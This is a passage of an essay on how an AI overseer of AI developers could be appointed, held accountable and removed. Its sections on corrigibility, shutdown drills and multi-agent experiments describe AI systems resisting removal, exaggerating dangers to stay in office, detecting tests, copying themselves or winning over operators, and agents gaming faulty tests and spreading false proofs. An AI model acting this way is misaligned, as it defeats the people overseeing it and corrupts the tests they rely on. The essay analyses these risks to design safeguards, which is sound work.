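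The voters bound by the office should then ratify the charter in a referendum. If the office's halts would also affect people abroad, their representatives have a claim to take part. The ballot should have separate questions on whether to create the office and who should hold it. Suppose 45% of voters want a human panel, 25% want a superintelligence and 30% want no overseer. If the ballot offered only a superintelligence or nothing, and everyone who wanted a panel preferred any overseer to none, the superintelligence would win by 70% to 30% despite being the first choice of only 25% of voters.

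The superintelligence also shouldn't advise voters during the campaign. In the Collective Intelligence Project's data, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. If the superintelligence helped millions of people decide whether to appoint it, it could create much of the consent that its appointment is supposed to depend on.

The office should end after four years unless voters renew it. If the overseer is an AI, a major upgrade should also require a new vote. In METR's latest measurements, the length of task that AI can manage doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so by the second year the system in office might be very different from the one voters approved. A panel that replaces two or three members a year changes much more slowly.

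Voters also need a real alternative when they decide whether to renew the superintelligence's term. If the country has let its human testers go, refusing to renew would leave nobody to check new releases, and people might vote to renew out of fear. The charter should therefore require funding for a human testing team throughout the AI's term, even if the AI does the work better.

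## Holding the overseer to account and removing it

A renewal vote every four years comes too late if the overseer goes wrong in its first month. It might approve one developer's releases without testing them, or suspend a harmless product and refuse to explain why. Somebody has to be able to discover this, demand an explanation and act before the next vote.

### Information, justification and consequences

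A widely used test of accountability comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an "actor", such as an official or an agency, and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It has three parts:

1. Information: the actor has to tell the forum what it has done.
2. Justification: the forum can ask questions, and the actor has to explain and defend its conduct.
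3. Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

Bovens counts fines, dismissal, a veto by the forum and damage to an official's public image as consequences. The forum doesn't have to impose them, as long as the actor could face them, and it can leave that task to someone else. An audit office, for instance, exposes waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

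An overseer that posted all its test results online but never had to answer questions would be transparent but not accountable. Consulting people in advance isn't enough either, because accountability concerns what the overseer has already done. The members of a citizens' assembly might help write the overseer's rules, but they would hold it to account only if they could later summon it to explain a decision.

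Central banks do fairly well on this test, partly because strength in one part of it can make up for weakness in another. Rost points to published minutes and press conferences as information, testimony to legislators as justification, and the appointment of new leaders as the main consequence. Until 1994 the US Federal Reserve didn't announce its interest rate decisions when it made them, so traders had to guess them from its market dealings. But Congress could still question its chairman, which eventually produced more information. In 1993, under pressure from the House banking committee, the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts of its meetings for years, and then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

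The European Central Bank faces weaker consequences for its decisions. Its president serves a single eight-year term, and no parliament can end that term early over a bad decision. But the president has to answer questions from the European Parliament several times a year, and the bank publishes an account of each policy meeting about four weeks later.

It also helps that anyone can see whether prices are rising, so legislators don't need a central bank to tell them that inflation is too high.

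### The bodies that oversee AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have a body that can overrule the company's managers on some questions:

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Its existing directors | At first, Meta and the co-chairs it had picked; later, mainly the board itself |
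| What it can compel | It elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors | It appoints and removes all the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release | Meta must obey its rulings on individual posts and reply to its policy advice |
| Who can remove its members | Mainly the other trustees, who vote on new terms each year | Mainly the other directors | The trustees who manage its funding, for breaking its code of conduct |
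| The public's part | None | Indirect, through California's elected attorney general | Users can appeal to it, and anyone can comment on its cases |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form doesn't by itself make directors accountable to the public. The company therefore gave a special share, which carries the power to elect most of the board, to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

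The seven founders hold another special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which usually makes a board slower to change.

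The trust can impose consequences on directors, but outsiders can impose very few on the trustees. When one trustee, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve, he had to testify to Congress and needed the Senate's approval for a second term. As a trustee, he doesn't have to testify regularly or win approval from anyone outside the trust and the company. Outsiders also have limited information about the trust. In early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, complained that the agreement governing the trust was still secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it restricted the trustees' choice of directors.

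Anthropic's staff have a small check on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills one designated seat or dismisses its holder without cause, and the company's employees then vote on the matter. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The trust's four of seven seats give it a majority of one, so losing a dispute over the designated seat could cost it that majority on a close question. Employees who own shares might not want a director who would delay a profitable release.

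It is also unclear who would decide on such a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says he had seen nothing that explicitly required Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on that decision. The trust could replace directors who had allowed a dangerous release, but by then it might be too late to recall the model.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation can intervene more directly. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee makes the first decision, so the committee has to be willing to overrule that decision. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may find it hard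 to ignore the potential profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board.

A board's legal power to dismiss someone may not be enough to remove them. On 17 November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode isn't direct evidence of what would happen in a safety emergency. But a board can make a dismissal last only if the organisation can manage without the person dismissed.

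Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts, not on the release of AI models, but it has had more practice at publicly questioning a company than the other two have. In 2021 it considered Meta's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. It asked the company, then called Facebook, 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. The board still reached a decision, upholding the suspension but ruling that it couldn't be left open-ended, and gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that fitted the company's own rules. When Meta loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, the board could do little more than criticise the company for acting hastily.

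On paper, OpenAI's foundation is the closest of these bodies to an overseer that can stop a dangerous step, and Meta's board gives the fullest public reasons. All of them are better at holding managers to account than at being accountable themselves. OpenAI's foundation is a partial exception, because the agreement gives California's attorney general, an elected official, some hold over it. An ordinary public regulator can do better. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on all three parts. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, questions manufacturers through advisory committees, and can order recalls. It also answers to Congress.

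### Why the checks can fail together

The Food and Drug Administration's reviewers can still judge most of the devices they approve, which tend to be narrow programs for tasks such as reading scans. Rost argues that accountability works differently once an overseer is so much more capable than people that nobody can evaluate it independently. Suppose a superintelligence suspends the contract-signing agents. It publishes 40,000 pages of analysis that no human expert can follow, so the public has information but can't use it. Legislators question the system for two days, and it answers everything convincingly. They could still remove it, but they can't tell whether it has done anything wrong.

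All three parts have therefore failed for the same reason. When a central bank publishes obscure minutes, legislators who understand monetary policy may still ask it hard questions. But questioning the superintelligence can't make up for reports that nobody understands, because nobody would understand its answers either.

If journalists, a legislative committee and an appointments panel all relied on the overseer's explanation, they would together give little more protection than any one of them alone. Two overseers that use the same tests likewise give little more protection than one.

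Rost may overstate how independent the checks are in ordinary institutions. Bovens describes these checks as stages of a single process, and a committee can't ask useful questions about a decision it doesn't know about. Much of central banks' accountability seems to come from outside evidence, especially prices. So whether the checks on an AI overseer fail together depends on what it oversees. People can find a failed payment in a bank's records, but they can't look up a catastrophe that the overseer claims to have prevented.

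Legislators could also dismiss an overseer they didn't understand, just as voters can remove a government without having followed its economic policy. Rost accepts that consequences are the easiest of the three parts to preserve. But if legislators can't tell good work from bad, the threat of dismissal encourages an overseer to make its work look good, which a superintelligence might do very well.

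It is also unclear what would count as a consequence for an AI. A fine or public embarrassment might mean nothing to it. The law could penalise the developer instead, for instance by cancelling its contract, but this would give the developer a reason to hide faults as well as a reason to look for them before anyone else found them. Correcting the overseer itself would mean retraining it, restricting it or switching it off.

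### Why a capable system might resist removal

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, restriction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. A system could lack it without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake. Suppose designers train an overseer to keep the number of hidden payments as low as possible. It predicts 1,000 next year if it stays in office and 5,000 if voters replace it with a human team. Anything that keeps it in office then serves its goal, including exaggerating the danger just before the vote. Staying in operation would serve many other goals too, because a system that is switched off can't pursue them.

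The designers might try to cancel out this incentive by giving the system credit for being switched off:

- If the credit is worth less than preventing 4,000 hidden payments, the system still has a reason to resist.
- If the credit is worth more, the system has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.
- If the two are exactly equal, the system has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to tell anyone that the off switch is broken.

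Rost considers corrigibility paradoxical in a superintelligence, since the system would have to accept limits that it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued being correctable, but reliably giving it that value is part of the unsolved problem of aligning AI with what people intend. Engineers might build limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how. The system might be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence that voters had appointed. Rost also leaves open that the system might work out for itself that it governs better if people trust it.

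A superintelligence is by definition strong enough to resist removal, but other AI systems need not be. For a narrow task such as matching payment records, it is safer to choose a system that couldn't resist than to trust a more capable one not to.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic tries to train its models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development, a goal it set out in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Claude may disagree, and it may refuse to help with something it finds wrong. But it shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape in order to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. Not undermining oversight generally takes priority when it conflicts with Claude's other ethical commitments.

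Anthropic wants Claude not to resist shutdown because training is imperfect, and a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. A model that resisted only when it was sure it was right would also resist when it was sure but mistaken. Anthropic accepts that Claude should therefore submit even when resisting would have been better.

The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on such corrections. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make the company responsible for the model, not that it has special wisdom. This makes sense for a commercial product, but an overseer of AI developers couldn't take its final orders from a developer. If Anthropic built the system that oversees the contract-signing agents, the system would have to accept shutdown by the legislature and refuse an order from Anthropic to treat Anthropic's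 own models leniently.

The designers would also have to decide what the overseer should do if two authorities disagreed. A president might order it to shut down despite losing a vote in the legislature, or to keep working after the legislature had dismissed it. An overseer that obeyed anyone with the right password would be easy to correct, but anyone who stole the password could take control of it.

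### Why corrigibility is hard to confirm

Officials could test an overseer by ordering 100 surprise shutdowns and restarting it after each one. If it obeys every time and can't tell a drill from a real order, officials can be fairly confident that it would resist less than about 3% of real orders, because a system that resisted more often would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. But if it recognises 80 of the drills and obeys them because it knows they are drills, only the other 20 are informative, and officials can rule out only a resistance rate above about 14%.

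Even that assumes the 20 unrecognised drills resemble a real dismissal. A system that accepts an hour's interruption because it expects to resume work might still resist a permanent shutdown.

Looking inside the system would help if researchers could read its intentions. Rost notes that current methods can pick out individual features in a large model, such as its representation of a concept, but don't explain its decisions.

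The power to remove an overseer therefore shouldn't depend only on its cooperation. Rost requires that people be able to override a system using only their own abilities. In practice, a human operator should be able to cut the overseer's power and network connections without its help, and developers' release systems should stop accepting its orders as soon as the legislature withdraws the overseer's authority. These measures would work against a weak system that disobeyed, but a superintelligence might defeat them by copying itself elsewhere or winning over the operators.

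Keeping human testers in reserve would also help with removing an overseer, because people who depend on it may resist, as OpenAI's staff and investors did when the board fired Altman. If every bank relied on an AI overseer to approve its payments, bankers might lobby to keep it even after the legislature had voted to remove it.

### AI systems that check one another

If people can't judge an AI overseer, other AI systems might do it for them. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that legislatures and courts should use AI this way, with humans still in charge, because they otherwise couldn't control a government that ran on superintelligence. Human employees can also check a government by refusing illegal orders or telling a newspaper about them, but Fisher expects those checks to disappear once machines do all the work.

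Whether AI systems can replace those restraints depends partly on how they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents to find out how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a particular test and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

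Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, which seldom cheated when it worked alone. A shared record of teammates' submissions changed its behaviour dramatically:

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
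| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Detecting misconduct was easier than stopping it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, as though it gave them permission. But the record also showed them working code, which may be why a rejected cheat could still tempt them.

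Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

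Three AI overseers that shared their findings might learn shortcuts from one another. Suppose one discovers that a payment agent passes the official test if the tester skips every transaction under £5. If its report counts as a success, the other two might start skipping small transactions as well. People would then mistake the three matching approvals for independent evidence.

The experiments don't establish how likely this is. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and the agents were doing work, not overseeing one another. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. This wouldn't justify relying on one company's models, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

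In a separate study, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematics problems to work on together. One of them found a flaw in the grading program. False proofs then spread through the agents' shared library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but could not stop the cheating. Fisher may therefore be too pessimistic about whether automated institutions will have whistleblowers. But whistleblowers need to report to someone who can act on their findings. Agents may also stay silent. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop a group of misbehaving OpenAI agents.

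These results suggest some precautions for AI overseers. Each system should submit its findings before it sees the others', and people should start a fresh copy for each new release. Officials should also keep some tests hidden and accept a result only after the system has passed them. Vaid found that an early warning helps much more than a late one. An overseer that suspects another of cheating should therefore be able to alert a human office immediately, and that office should be able to suspend the disputed approval.

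### Comparing the remedies

Mutual checking still leaves people to settle disputes between the systems. Several other remedies could help them do it, and each supplies a different part of Bovens's test:

| Remedy | What it mainly provides | Does it depend on judging the overseer's work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment | Consequences | Partly, when choosing or replacing members | Appointers may pick allies or fail to agree |
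| Independent technical staff | Justification | Yes | They may fall behind or share the overseer's blind spots |
| Public records | Information | Yes, except for simple facts such as dates | Nobody may be able to interpret them |
| Courts | Justification and consequences | Not for clear legal limits | They are often slow and need a case to decide |
| Citizen juries | Justification and consequences | Yes, with help from experts | A persuasive overseer could mislead them |
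| Expiry unless renewed | Consequences | No | It does nothing until the term ends |

Separate appointment would correct a weakness of the company bodies, whose members largely choose their successors or owe their positions to the company. For a human panel of seven, the legislature might choose three members, the courts two and a citizens' assembly two, so none could appoint a majority. Responsibility for an AI overseer should be divided in the same way, so the company that built it shouldn't also test it, and neither the builder nor the testers should control the off switch.

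The testers would need secure jobs and their own computers. They could use AI, as Fisher recommends, but it should come from a different developer from the overseer's, because a single flaw could otherwise mislead both the overseer and the testers. People should also check the testers' AI against problems with known answers. The testers should repeat a random sample of the cases in which the overseer took no action, as well as those in which it ordered a halt, because if the overseer had quietly stopped testing a favoured developer's products, there would be no halts of those products to examine.

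Public records make it possible to hold the overseer to account if they list every release it considered, the tests it ran and who contacted it about the result. Some details, such as instructions for emptying a bank account, would have to stay secret for a while. The overseer could deposit those with a court when it made its decision, so that nobody could rewrite them after something went wrong. Vaid's results are a reason to keep the full record from other AI overseers until they have finished their own tests.

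Courts are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a halt ran too long or whether the overseer ran the test it cited. They are less useful when the overseer followed every rule but may still be wrong. The law could let suppliers and customers sue, not just developers, because an overseer that is too lenient harms people who aren't trying to release an AI system.

A jury of citizens chosen by lottery could consider broader complaints, such as whether the overseer had become biased. It would hear from the overseer, the technical staff and the people who complained, and could then suspend the overseer until the legislature voted. The main advantage is that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe or frighten, but this doesn't help if the overseer has won over most of the population. If it had won over 20%, its supporters would have about a one in 2,700 chance of forming a majority on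 a jury of 25. If it had won over 60%, perhaps through an AI assistant that most people used, the chance would be about 85%.

The rules for removal shouldn't reward developers for attacking the overseer. If every halt ended when the overseer left office, a company with a suspended product could gain a great deal by getting the overseer dismissed. Existing halts should therefore run until their normal deadlines, and a human office should take over the power to order new ones.

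An AI overseer should also be easier to remove than a human one. Human officials need protection from dismissal without cause, so that they can make unpopular decisions without fearing for their jobs. An AI may have no such fear, and anyone who removes one by mistake can reinstall it. The developer would still worry about losing the contract, and might train the next version to please legislators. The contract could reduce that temptation by paying the developer the full term's fee even if the legislature dismissed the system, unless the developer had concealed a fault.

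Letting the overseer's authority expire after a fixed term is the remedy that works best when the overseer is far more capable than people, because they don't have to prove that it did anything wrong. If they can't tell whether it is doing a good job, they can let its authority lapse. Expiry also shifts the burden of persuasion from the overseer's critics to its supporters, who have to win a vote to keep it. A superintelligence could still persuade people to renew its term when they shouldn't. If it refused to stop when the term ended, expiry would remove its legal right to continue but would not itself make it stop.
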